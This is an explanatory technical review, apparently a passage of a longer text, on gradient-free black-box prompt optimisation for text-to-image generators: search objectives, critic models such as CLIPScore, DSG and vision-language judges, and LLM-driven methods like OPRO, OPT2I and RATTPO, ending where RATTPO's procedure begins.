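# Gradient-free black-box prompt optimisation for text-to-image models

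## What is being optimised, and what does black-box access allow?

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Two prompts with the same meaning can produce quite different images, so people often rephrase a request several times before they get what they wanted. Prompt optimisation automates this rephrasing. In the gradient-free, black-box form, the optimising program has roughly the same access to the generator as an ordinary customer. It submits text, receives images (or refusals), and passes the images to a second model, called a critic, which returns a judgement such as a numerical score. It does not read or change the generator's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers use this method to bring images closer to what a user asked for, and safety testers use it to look for prompts that produce forbidden output.

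### From prompt to picture

Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, divide a typical generator into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network gradually turns random noise into a compressed image that fits those numbers. A decoder expands the compressed image into pixels. Autoregressive generators instead build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes word by word. They draw each piece from a probability distribution, so their output also varies from run to run, as *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports.

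The random starting point is the noise sample. Users usually see it as a seed, a whole number from which the software generates the noise. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different image, sometimes a much better or worse one.

An image's quality depends on both the prompt and the random noise used to generate it. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts on several generators and scored every image with PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The average score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The noise sample determined where an image fell within its prompt's range, and a sample that scored well on one prompt had almost no tendency to score well on another. They compare the process to a slot machine. By extension, a new seed is another pull of the lever and a new prompt is a different machine. However,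 the 50 prompts described different scenes, so some of the variation between them must come from the difficulty of the subject rather than the wording.

Abdulrahman and colleagues ran a cleaner test of wording by keeping the generator and seed fixed and changing only the text. A large language model rewrote each prompt, and a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) checked what share of the user's requirements the image met. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rewriting raised that share from 37.7% to 50.8% on benchmarks where the generator has to infer content, such as the bare branches of "a cherry tree in winter". On benchmarks whose prompts merely lacked detail, the share rose only from 69.3% to 72.1%. Newer generators gained at least as much on the inference prompts, with FLUX.2-klein rising from 47.4% to 61.8% and Qwen-Image-2.1 from 42.0% to 61.6%.

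An experiment in *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests where such gains come from. The researchers printed short tasks and questions on a card and had generators write the answer in an empty box. Qwen-Image-2.1 answered none correctly from the card alone. It answered 86.0% correctly after a language model expanded the prompt, but none when the researchers deleted only the answer from the expanded version. The generator could draw the answer but not work it out. Some prompts therefore fail simply because they leave out something the picture needs.

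Wording affects the image even when the prompt leaves nothing out. In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared images from pairs of logically equivalent prompts, for example with the order of two animals swapped. They found mismatches in objects, counts or positions in 59% of cases for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3. Both are older models, and some of the disagreement may come from the noise sample, since running the same prompt twice can also give mismatched images.

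### What current generators still get wrong

A search tries to remove fairly specific faults. In August 2026, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad sent four commercial systems the 48 hardest prompts from a collection of about 7,000 photograph descriptions (*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*). One language model wrote a weighted checklist for each image, and a different one marked the image against it. The final score is the points earned, minus penalties for errors the generator introduced, as a percentage of the points available.

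| Generator | Score (of 100) | Commonest missed requests | Commonest introduced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 | wrong count (9), wrong spatial relation (7) | garbled text (16), broken geometry (12) |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | wrong count (8), missing element (4) | garbled text (19), broken geometry (16) |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | missing element (24), garbled text (12) | garbled text (27), broken geometry (24) |
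| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | garbled text (20), wrong count (12) | garbled text (29), broken geometry (27) |

One prompt asked for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8 at an indoor pool. Only FLUX.2 numbered the blocks correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the four boys but garbled the numbers and put extra swimmers on the deck, while Hunyuan 3.0 drew three swimmers and labelled the blocks "5/4, 2/5, and 8/6". Abdoli and colleagues attribute such errors to architecture: a generator has no separate symbol for "exactly four", so the count has to emerge from a smooth mapping between text and pixels. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

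The 2.5-point gap between the two leaders is too small to support any conclusion. Each system produced one image per prompt with no fixed seed, no human checked the marking, and the marking model belongs to the same family as the winner. The counts are more useful, and since nobody tuned the prompts, they describe the starting point for a search. The benchmark did not include OpenAI's generators. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* still advises developers to check the spelling and legibility of any text in the output, and the placement of labels in complex layouts.

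### The objective

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, which introduces a search method named RATTPO, write the problem as follows:

$$p^{\star} = \underset{p \in \mathcal{M}(p_0)}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R(G(p,\epsilon),\,p_0)\big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the prompt the user typed, and $\mathcal{M}(p_0)$ is the set of all prompts that keep its meaning. The generator $G$ turns a candidate $p$ from that set and a noise sample $\epsilon$ into an image, $G(p,\epsilon)$. The score $R$ measures how well the image serves $p_0$, which might mean agreement with the text, general appeal, or one person's taste. $\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}$ averages the score over all possible noise samples, and $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest average. Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) had stated nearly the same objective for their method, OPT2I,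 in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*.

The user's prompt, $p_0$, appears twice in the formula. Images are scored against it so that the search can't raise the score by simplifying the request. If they were scored against the rewritten prompt, the search could shorten a request for four boys on numbered blocks to "swimmers at a pool" and score highly with an image that matches those words perfectly. The set $\mathcal{M}(p_0)$ limits the search to prompts that keep the user's meaning. This matters when the score measures something like beauty, because a lovely picture of the wrong scene could still score well. No program can list the members of $\mathcal{M}(p_0)$, so in practice RATTPO instructs a language model to preserve the meaning. Kim, Cha and colleagues had another model compare the final prompts with the originals, and it found no drift for RATTPO.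 On the harder of two prompt sets, it found that Promptist, a rewriter trained in advance, had changed the style, objects, attributes, counts or relations in 7.8% to 15.6% of prompts, depending on which of these it checked.

The average over all noise is out of reach, so a search settles for $\bar{R}(p)$, the mean score over $n$ samples:

$$\bar{R}(p) = \frac{R(G(p,\epsilon_1),\,p_0) + \cdots + R(G(p,\epsilon_n),\,p_0)}{n}$$

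RATTPO uses ten samples per candidate and OPT2I uses four. The random error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so using four images instead of one halves the error and using ten cuts it to about a third. But more samples per candidate also means generating more images. In the main RATTPO experiments, the prompt budget (the number of candidates the search may try for one request) was 160, so at ten images each, the search could generate 1,600 images for one user's prompt.

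Averaging still leaves a bias, because the search keeps the prompt with the highest of 160 noisy averages, and luck has probably inflated that average somewhat. Kim, Cha and colleagues therefore score the winning prompt again on ten noise samples that the search never used, and report the new score. Both teams also reuse the same samples for every candidate where they can, so that no prompt wins because it was tested on easier noise. This precaution may matter less than it seems, since Mañas and colleagues saw no substantial difference without it.

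*VisualPrompter* (2025) tested five seeds on two generators and found that the choice of seed had a negligible effect on its results. Those results were averaged over more than a thousand prompts, so random differences between images cancelled out. A search for one user has a single prompt and only a few images for each rewording, so the choice of seed can still affect which rewording scores best.

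The formula rewards a prompt that does well on average across random seeds. Someone who needs one good picture might reasonably care more about the best of twenty images than about their mean, and the two criteria can favour different prompts.

### Three levels of access

What a search can observe depends on who runs it.

| | User of a closed service | User of downloadable weights | Developer of the service |
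|---|---|---|---|
| Text that reaches the generator | May differ from the text submitted | Under the user's control | Visible before and after rewriting |
| Noise sample | Often hidden | Settable | Settable |
| Internal calculations | Hidden | Readable | Readable |
| Refusals | Visible, often without the cause | Only from filters the user installs | Visible with the cause |

For GPT-Image-2.6, the request settings listed in OpenAI's guide include the model, quality, amount of planning, size, background and file format, but not a seed. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says a customer can ask for several images in one request. The sample response in OpenAI's API reference contains an image, counts of the text and image tokens used, and a field for a revised prompt.

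Many services pass the customer's text through a language model before generating an image. Chu and colleagues could test GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Nano Banana 2.1 only with this step running, because users cannot switch it off. For such a service, $G$ in the formula covers both the rewriting step and the image model, and $\epsilon$ includes any randomness in the rewriting. The rewriting may remove a careful one-word change. The search can still work, since it uses only inputs and scores, but it becomes harder to say why a given wording helped.

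Downloadable weights let a user take measurements inside a model that are impossible through a closed service. Chu and colleagues decoded the signals that Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder passes to its image network. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the right answer was among the ten most likely words, although the generator wrote none of those answers. Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, measured how strongly the first few denoising steps respond to the main words of a prompt, and used this to discard poor seeds before finishing the images.

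Most experiments on black-box search use generators whose weights the experimenters have. RATTPO's main tests, for example, ran on SDXL-Turbo, a downloadable model, with the noise samples fixed throughout. The method needs only images and scores, but many customers of image-generation services cannot fix the noise in this way.

### Why not follow a gradient?

A gradient shows, for each number that goes into a calculation, how much the result would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. A program that can compute the gradient of the score can use it to choose which way to adjust its input, without trying the alternatives one at a time.

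This method is hard to apply to prompts because they consist of separate words, and there is nothing one per cent of the way from "three" to "four". Inside the generator, a table assigns a list of numbers to each word, and *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a table lookup cannot be differentiated with respect to the word. The length of the sampling process is a second obstacle. To find out how a word affected the finished image, a program must work backwards through every denoising step and keep the intermediate results in memory. Wang and colleagues put the requirement at about 750 gigabytes for 50 steps of an early Stable Diffusion model, which at 870 million parameters is small by present standards.

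Researchers have also found approximations that get round both problems, so for someone who has the weights, they only affect how much computing is needed and how accurate the result is. But a closed service doesn't expose the internal calculations needed to compute a gradient. A critic that runs behind someone else's interface also makes the gradient unavailable, even when the generator is open. Gradient-free search, also called zero-order search, uses only the returned scores.

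### The loop

All of these searches repeat the same four steps: propose prompts, generate images from them, judge the images, and update the information used to propose the next prompts. OPT2I is a simple example. It generates four images from the user's prompt, scores each against that prompt and averages the scores. A language model then receives up to five of the best prompts so far, with their scores and some detail on what matched, and writes five new versions, which go to the image generator in turn. The search stops after 30 rounds, or earlier if a prompt reaches a perfect score, and returns the best prompt found. Other methods keep this cycle but replace the language model with random word changes, or the numerical score with a written diagnosis.

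Unlike a search, a rewriter writes one improved version of the user's prompt without looking at any images. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes this as common practice among open models. Developers can use a general language model as it is or train one for the task. Training Promptist took 80 days of computing on a single graphics processor, according to Kim, Cha and colleagues. With either approach, each request needs one extra call to a language model. A search has to generate new images for every request, but it can respond to what the generator got wrong on that prompt. If three swimmers appear where the user asked for four, the next round of proposals can take that into account.

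## What can a critic tell the search about an image?

A critic may return a single number, a list of answers or a paragraph of criticism. More detailed feedback gives the search more information for writing the next prompt, but it usually takes more computation, and every added statement about the image can be wrong.

### One similarity number

The cheapest critics use CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an image and a text that belong together get embeddings that point in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced a measure based on this for judging machine-written captions of existing images. Researchers later used it the other way round, to judge generated images against a prompt. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty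 Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of the text, $v$ is the embedding of the image, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Papers on image generation often leave out the multiplier, so their values are usually around 0.3.

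According to *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a value of 0.3 is low for a realistic picture and high for pixel art. This matters less to a search than to a benchmark, because a search compares rewordings of one request, but it could mislead a search if some rewordings change the style.

CLIP also handles attributes and relations badly. Mañas and colleagues cite earlier criticism that it treats a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order. For the prompt "three red cups on a blue table", an image of three blue cups on a red table can score high because every word matches something in the picture, even though both colours are on the wrong object. This is probably because CLIP learned to match each image with its own caption among many others. The other captions usually described quite different scenes, so recognising the objects was enough.

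*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a person hitting a drum that has sand on it. Of five generators, only Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the sand flying up from the drum. CLIPScore ranked that image last, at 0.266, and gave the highest score, 0.328, to one of the failures. Hayes and colleagues chose this case to show the advantage of their own critic, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

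### Scores for parts of the prompt

In their first experiments with OPT2I, Mañas and colleagues found a single number "too coarse" to guide the language model that rewrites the prompt. If one prompt scores 62 and another 65, the scores show which did better, but not whether an image had the wrong number of cups or was missing a table. The language model has to infer what went wrong from the differences between the prompts, and some of the difference in score may be noise.

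Their first remedy was to compute a CLIPScore for each noun phrase and average the results. From "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow", the program extracts "a bike", "the ground" and "snow", and the language model receives all three scores. A low score for "snow" shows that the prompt should emphasise it. But this method ignores the words that connect the phrases, so a bike standing upright beside a patch of snow could score well. A version that followed the grammatical structure of the sentence did no better.

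### Questions and answers

TIFA, a method from 2023, scores images by question answering instead of similarity. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. Cho and colleagues report that TIFA reached a Kendall's τ of 0.472 with human ratings, against 0.231 for CLIPScore. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs that the metric and the human raters rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

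Some of TIFA's questions covered two facts at once, and others repeated each other. A vision-language model could also answer that an image had no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. Cho and colleagues designed the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) to prevent these problems. A language model breaks the prompt into atomic propositions, which are claims about the image that are either true or false and cannot be divided further. It then turns each proposition into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. If the answer to "is there a motorcycle?" is no, the program skips the question about its colour.

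"Three red cups on a blue table" gives six propositions. Suppose the generator draws two red cups on a bare floor:

| Proposition | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There are cups | nothing | pass |
| The cups are red | cups | pass |
| There are three cups | cups | fail |
| There is a table | nothing | fail |
| The table is blue | table | skipped |
| The cups are on the table | cups and table | skipped |

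Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* that a skipped question earns nothing but still counts towards the total. The score is therefore 2/6. The image loses three points for the missing table and one for the missing cup. Two red cups on a blue table would score 5/6, so the score depends partly on how many details the user attached to each object. The separate answers are more useful to a search than the score, because each failure points to a phrase that may need repair. Liu and colleagues also record whether a failed item is absent, like the table, or present but wrong, like the number of cups.

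Three experts checked DSG's questions for 30 prompts. They judged 96.5% to be atomic and 97.5% to be free of duplication, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's. Whether better questions give a better score depends on the model that answers them. Cho and colleagues found that τ rose from 0.323 with TIFA's questions to 0.458 with DSG's when Google's PaLI answered them, but only from 0.360 to 0.364 when Instruct-BLIP did.

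For OPT2I, DSG seems to have worked better than the noun-phrase scores. On a set of difficult prompts, the best rewrites gained up to 17% with DSG feedback and less than 7% with the noun-phrase scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mañas and colleagues measured each gain with the score that the search was raising, and they reported one as a difference in points and the other as a ratio. Kim and colleagues' newer method, RATTPO, suggests that a single number can be enough. It gives its language model only a total score for each prompt, and it matched OPT2I on DSG. It does this by asking the language model to compare high-scoring and low-scoring prompts and guess what raises the score. So a language model can recover some of the missing detail if it sees enough scored prompts.

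DSG's questions come from the prompt, so they miss faults the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a six-fingered hand reaching for one of the cups might not lower the score. *DynEval* (2026), which presents a rival evaluator, shows examples in which TIFA and other alignment measures gave scores far from people's ratings, and in which popular benchmarks scored distorted images highly. Vague requests are also hard to score, because even human raters can disagree about them. Cho and colleagues found such disagreement over whether images met a prompt's request for a "highly detailed" painting.

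### Learned preferences and grades

Preference models such as ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) predict which images people will like. Developers show people two images for the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train a model to give the chosen image a higher score. A common training rule is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer $A$. Such a score can register beauty and visible damage, which DSG leaves out, but it comes without reasons, and it reflects the people who supplied the choices. HPSv2.1 learned from more than 640,000 comparisons. When *TASTE* (2026) tested it on graphic design, it picked the image that professional designers preferred only 54.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was still the best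 system in the comparison.

Preference scores don't handle logic well either. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 600 images whose prompts included negations, such as "a non-wooden bench". None of the six similarity and preference scores it tested had a τ above 0.277.

A multimodal language model can grade an image more flexibly. It receives the prompt, the image and scoring instructions, and returns a score, possibly with separate scores for accuracy and appearance. VQAScore, a simpler related method, uses as its score the probability a vision-language model assigns to the image showing what the text describes.

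Graders tend to be lenient. *AtelierEval* (2026) found that they had difficulty separating "good" images from "perfect" ones. After a few rounds of search, most of the surviving candidates are good, and if they all get the same mark, there is no basis for choosing between them. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model's marks for prompt relevance had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's marks, about as high as the correlation between people. The model was worse than a second person at judging visual defects. It was too forgiving of unreadable text and misaligned layouts, which are among the most important faults for a search to remove.

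### Comparisons and written criticism

A critic can also compare two images and choose the better one, instead of scoring each separately. This avoids the need for a consistent scale, and some search methods need only these choices. However, the number of evaluations rises faster with the number of images if every pair is compared. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that scoring a group takes one evaluation per image. Eight images therefore take eight evaluations to score, but 28 to compare in every pair.

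The order of the images can also decide the result. *TASTE* swapped the two images and asked each model again. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of verdicts favoured the same position after the swap, and therefore the other image. When a model chose the same image in both orders, its agreement with designers was between 55% and 66%. Running both orders and treating contradictory answers as a tie removes the bias but doubles the number of model calls.

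Models also pick a winner between images that people consider about equal. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three models which of two images gave stronger evidence of a particular value, such as a cultural attitude. The majority of people judged 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the majority of models did so for only five. When people preferred one image, the models agreed with them in 22 of 30 cases. A search that relies on such choices could run for many rounds on differences that its user would not notice.

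Written criticism gives the most detail. For a welcome sign with a long inscription, FineGRAIN's critic quoted both the requested sentence and the one in the image, and named the words the generator had added. It also returned a yes-or-no verdict and a number. The number is still useful because a search must eventually rank its candidates, and numbers can be averaged over ten noise samples while written criticism can't.

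Even when a critic correctly identifies an image's faults, acting on its advice may not improve the picture. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had critics inspect images and write instructions for two image-editing programs over several rounds. With one program, the average score for matching the prompt rose from 5.85 for the original images to 7.89 after a single ordinary edit and 8.16 after guided editing. But guided editing did worse than the single edit on all six measures of visual quality with both programs, and some later images had blocks of stray colour or dense speckles. Damage can accumulate over repeated edits, whereas a prompt search generates each image afresh, so it may avoid this problem.

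### How accurate are model judges?

Averaging over more images reduces random error, but it does not help when the critic makes the same mistake every time. A critic that can't read small lettering will misjudge it in every image, and the search may learn to exploit the error.

In FineGRAIN (December 2025), Hayes and colleagues measured a critic's accuracy on each type of fault. They defined 27 types of failure, wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each, and generated more than 3,750 images with five open models. A person marked whether each image showed the failure. For the critic, a vision-language model, Molmo-72B, answered a question suited to the fault, such as how many apples there were, and a language model compared the answer with the prompt. The verdict matched the human label 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, with a cut-off of 0.9, matched it 57.7% of the time. It reached 84% on whether colours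 were on the right objects but less than 30% on written text. In a further comparison of three vision-language models, accuracy ranged from 74% to 77%.

FineGRAIN's critic came close to human performance on counts and long text, but disagreed with people on more than half of the images in the "surreal" category. The good results need some caution, because no generator produced a single correct image for either category in the main set of prompts. A critic that rejected all of those images would have agreed with people perfectly, but a search also needs the critic to recognise a correct image when one appears.

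A model's agreement with human judgements of an image depends heavily on how it is questioned. Elfatairy and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When Qwen3-VL-32B answered one question about the whole prompt, κ was 0.48. With a separate question for each object and statement, it rose to 0.74, above the 0.66 that individual people reached against the majority of the other annotators. Negated questions, such as "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", lowered it to 0.67, and some smaller models lost far more. Their own checker, which uses object detectors and geometric rules instead of a language model, reached 0.72 with a fraction of the memory, although they had tuned its thresholds on some human-labelled images.

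For counting and measuring, it helps to make the critic collect evidence first. In *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a model drew a box around each object, or a line along a compass needle, and checked that the marks fitted. An ordinary program then did the counting or geometry. On 117 hard questions, agreement with people rose from 68.4% when the model answered directly to 91.5% with the marks. The full procedure needs an average of 59.5 model readings per image, which would be about 95,000 readings for the 1,600 images that RATTPO can generate for one request. The procedure is therefore better suited to checking a few final candidates than to scoring every image.

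The choice of judge matters too. On layout errors, *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) found κ values from 0.47 to 0.81 across four models, with the small Qwen3-VL-8B scoring highest. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% of counting questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73%, though the percentages imply only about 26 such questions. Gemini beat the best of five human experts by about eight points overall, but scored 60% on image quality, where that expert scored 66%. A model may therefore judge an image's content well but its appearance poorly.

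Judges also tend to report seeing what the prompt asked for, even when the image doesn't show it. Hayes and colleagues found that a vision-language model judged some faults less accurately when it could read the original prompt, because it became more likely to confirm what the prompt said. Withholding the prompt may not remove this tendency. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested never saw the prompt, but when they misread an image that differed from it, 88.6% of their wrong answers matched the intended content. That figure overstates the effect because many questions had only two possible answers, so the only wrong answer was the intended one.

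Older automatic checkers can make the opposite mistake and reject good images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that the checker of GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, had rejected, and it accepted 190 of them. No person checked which of the two was right, but a search that used the old checker might have thrown away many good images.

Raw agreement rates can overstate how well a judge matches human judgement. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on 66.5% of image outputs. Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.28 on a scale much like κ. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because a second model used to check the first may share its mistakes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the models agreed with one another at a κ of 0.55, but the best of them reached only 0.30 with the human majority.

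## How does a language model improve a prompt from scores and criticism?

Many recent searches use a general-purpose language model to improve the prompts after a critic has judged a batch of images. The model reads the user's request, some of the prompts tried so far and the critic's feedback on them, then writes new prompts. Its weights stay fixed, so anything it learns about the generator or the score during the search comes from the text in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

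### Optimisation by prompting

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* and named it OPRO, short for optimisation by prompting. They mainly used one language model to write instructions that would help a second model solve more school maths problems. At each step, the first model received a meta-prompt containing a list of the 20 best instructions so far with their accuracies, three example problems, and a request for a new instruction with the highest possible score. The program sent the meta-prompt eight times to get eight new instructions, tested them on a sample of problems and added the results to the list.

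One run began with the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which gave an accuracy of 60.5% on the sample. By the sixth step, "Let's do the math!" had raised this to 78.2%. The best instruction, to take a deep breath and work step by step, reached 80.2% but did not appear until step 107.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this kind of progress could come from luck alone, given enough wordings. They asked for 50 instructions at once, showing the model only the starting instruction and its score. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, while the step-by-step search had found a much better one after about 40 candidates. Results got worse when the meta-prompt left out the scores, even though it still listed the old instructions in order of quality. They also got worse when the list ran from best to worst instead of worst to best, possibly because language models tend to imitate whatever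 is nearest the end of their input.

On simple numerical problems, the models could follow a trend. If the error fell as they moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to try (8, 4) next. But they did badly on larger problems. All three found the shortest route through 10 cities, but with 50 cities GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest route, and the other two models' routes were more than twice its length. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes such limits to the model misreading the structure of the problem or making mistakes in carrying out a sound plan.

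Wording is harder to optimise than a pair of numbers because small changes can have large and irregular effects. In Yang and colleagues' tests, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but an instruction that combined them scored only 49.4%. A language model that merges two good prompts may produce a bad one, so the search has to test every proposal.

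Later methods changed the language model's input. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) lists one method that replaces the raw history with a ranking of the candidates, and another that supplies a detailed record of how each candidate ran.

### Criticism from GPT-4V

Yang and colleagues also showed the model problems that the second model had got wrong. This made little difference, and they concluded that the errors alone did not show what was wrong with the instruction. A critic that explains the fault might help more.

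Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this on images in *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models*, using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as the generator and GPT-4V as the critic. They chose 100 sentences about actions, attributes and relations, such as "there is less milk than orange juice". DALL-E 3 expanded each sentence into a longer prompt and generated an image from it. GPT-4V then received the image, the original sentence and the current prompt, and returned a judgement of whether the image was right, a brief explanation of any fault and a rewritten prompt. The program repeated this for three rounds, with no numerical score.

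In the milk example, GPT-4V detected that the milk bottle looked fuller than the juice. The final prompt specified a bottle of milk beside a larger bottle of orange juice, which gave the generator a visible size difference to draw.

Two volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well the images matched the sentences, and the average rose from 2.62 to 3.56. For comparison, two designers with a year's experience of AI image tools wrote prompts by hand, and their average rose from 2.28 to 2.86. The experiment had no control in which GPT-4V rewrote the prompts without seeing the images, so it can't separate the effect of the criticism from that of more detailed wording or a fresh noise sample.

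Rewriting could also introduce mistakes. One final prompt asked for fewer spoons than forks, when the original sentence had asked for the reverse. Liu, Lin and colleagues attribute this failure to DALL-E 3's trouble with counting, but an image that matched the final prompt exactly would still have been wrong.

Developers still combine written criticism with scores. In *PRISM* (2026), a critic returns a written diagnosis and a score for each of three qualities: agreement with the prompt, beauty and likely human preference. *PRISM* uses this feedback to train a prompt rewriter that can then handle new requests.

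### OPT2I step by step

OPT2I, from 2024, applied OPRO to image prompts. OPRO searches for one instruction for a whole set of problems, whereas OPT2I runs a new search for each picture. OPT2I starts with no training examples, so it builds its own during the search.

The meta-prompt describes the language model as an expert at optimising image prompts and includes the user's request. It then gives the history of the best prompts so far, listed from worst to best, each with a score from 0 to 100. When DSG is the critic, the history also includes the result for every question, which can show, for example, that an image had a horse and an astronaut but the wrong one was riding.

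Under the instructions, the model must then write five paraphrases that keep the meaning and score higher than everything on the list. It should concentrate on whatever the images got wrong, preferably by substituting or reordering words rather than adding them. The model writes all five in one reply, which helps it avoid repeating itself. The program then scores each new prompt on the same four seeds and updates the history.

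Mañas and colleagues write the proposal step as

$$P_t = f\big(C(\{p_0\} \cup P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_{t-1})\big)$$

where $P_t$ is the set of prompts written in round $t$, $p_0$ is the user's prompt and $f$ is the language model. The function $C$ chooses which earlier prompts and scores the model will see. In OPT2I, $C$ keeps the best five. Much of the later work on these searches consists of finding a better $C$.

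In an example from Mañas and colleagues' conference slides, the request is "a horse riding an astronaut". The first image shows both, but the astronaut is on the horse, so the image passes two of three questions and scores 0.67. The revised prompt describes a horse mounted on top of an astronaut, with its legs around the astronaut's body, and the new image scores 1. Across their examples, the language model often described a missing object in more detail or moved it to the start of the prompt.

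Mañas and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 captions of everyday scenes from MSCOCO and 185 harder prompts from PartiPrompts. The largest average gains were a 12.2% relative increase in noun-phrase CLIPScore on MSCOCO and a rise of 24.9 points in DSG on PartiPrompts. The two figures are not comparable because they measure different things.

### The margin over plain paraphrasing

A simpler method gets most of OPT2I's gain. As a baseline, Mañas and colleagues had the language model write 150 paraphrases of the user's prompt without feedback, and the program scored them all and kept the best. OPT2I could also try up to 150 prompts, in 30 rounds of five.

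| Generator | Language model | Score | PartiPrompts: paraphrasing | PartiPrompts: OPT2I | MSCOCO: paraphrasing | MSCOCO: OPT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM-2.1 | Llama 2 | Noun-phrase CLIPScore | +8.00 | +10.34 | +9.96 | +11.88 |
| LDM-2.1 | GPT-3.5 | Noun-phrase CLIPScore | +8.06 | +9.33 | +9.81 | +10.35 |
| CDM-M | Llama 2 | Noun-phrase CLIPScore | +10.29 | +12.13 | +11.00 | +12.21 |
| LDM-2.1 | Llama 2 | DSG | +19.22 | +22.24 | +10.67 | +11.21 |
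| LDM-2.1 | GPT-3.5 | DSG | +19.09 | +19.77 | +10.53 | +10.85 |
| CDM-M | Llama 2 | DSG | +22.24 | +24.93 | +10.53 | +11.07 |

OPT2I won all 12 comparisons, but by at most about three points. Paraphrasing without feedback achieved between 77% and 97% of OPT2I's gain.

The MSCOCO prompts left little room for improvement because their average DSG score was 86.5% before the search began, and about 40% of them already had a perfect score. Excluding the prompts with perfect scores raises both gains with Llama 2 and LDM-2.1, to 17.74 points for paraphrasing and 18.63 for OPT2I, but OPT2I still leads by less than one point. The same exclusion on PartiPrompts widens OPT2I's lead slightly, to 3.4 points.

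Paraphrasing does well because choosing the best of 150 attempts is itself a search. Some wordings score higher because they suit the generator, and others because they happen to suit the particular noise samples. When Mañas and colleagues used one image per prompt instead of four or ten, the best prompts showed larger gains, as we would expect if the search was partly fitting the wording to a single noise sample.

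In another baseline, the language model also wrote 150 prompts in one go, but was first given feedback on how the user's own prompt had scored. With Llama 2 and LDM-2.1, the DSG gain on PartiPrompts was 19.69 points, compared with 19.22 for paraphrasing and 22.24 for the full search. With GPT-3.5, this baseline was slightly worse than paraphrasing. Feedback on one prompt therefore helped very little, and most of OPT2I's advantage over paraphrasing came from repeating the cycle.

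The comparison changes for someone who only wants a few good images. Mañas and colleagues generated 600 images with each method and looked at the highest-scoring ones. OPT2I still came first, but generating every image from the original prompt beat paraphrasing it, perhaps because some paraphrases strayed too far from the request.

The scores also missed some failures. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised prompt scored 100% on DSG, although the images still had the wrong number of teacups.

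### RATTPO infers what the score favours

OPT2I's instructions describe the score to the language model, and Mañas and colleagues wrote a separate version for each of their two scores. Writing these descriptions becomes a burden if the score changes often, and may be impossible if the score represents one person's taste. RATTPO omits the description, so the language model has to infer from past results what seems to raise the score.

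Kim, Cha and colleagues have changed the method considerably since the first version, *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which wrote a single hint each round. The version of November 2026 works as follows:

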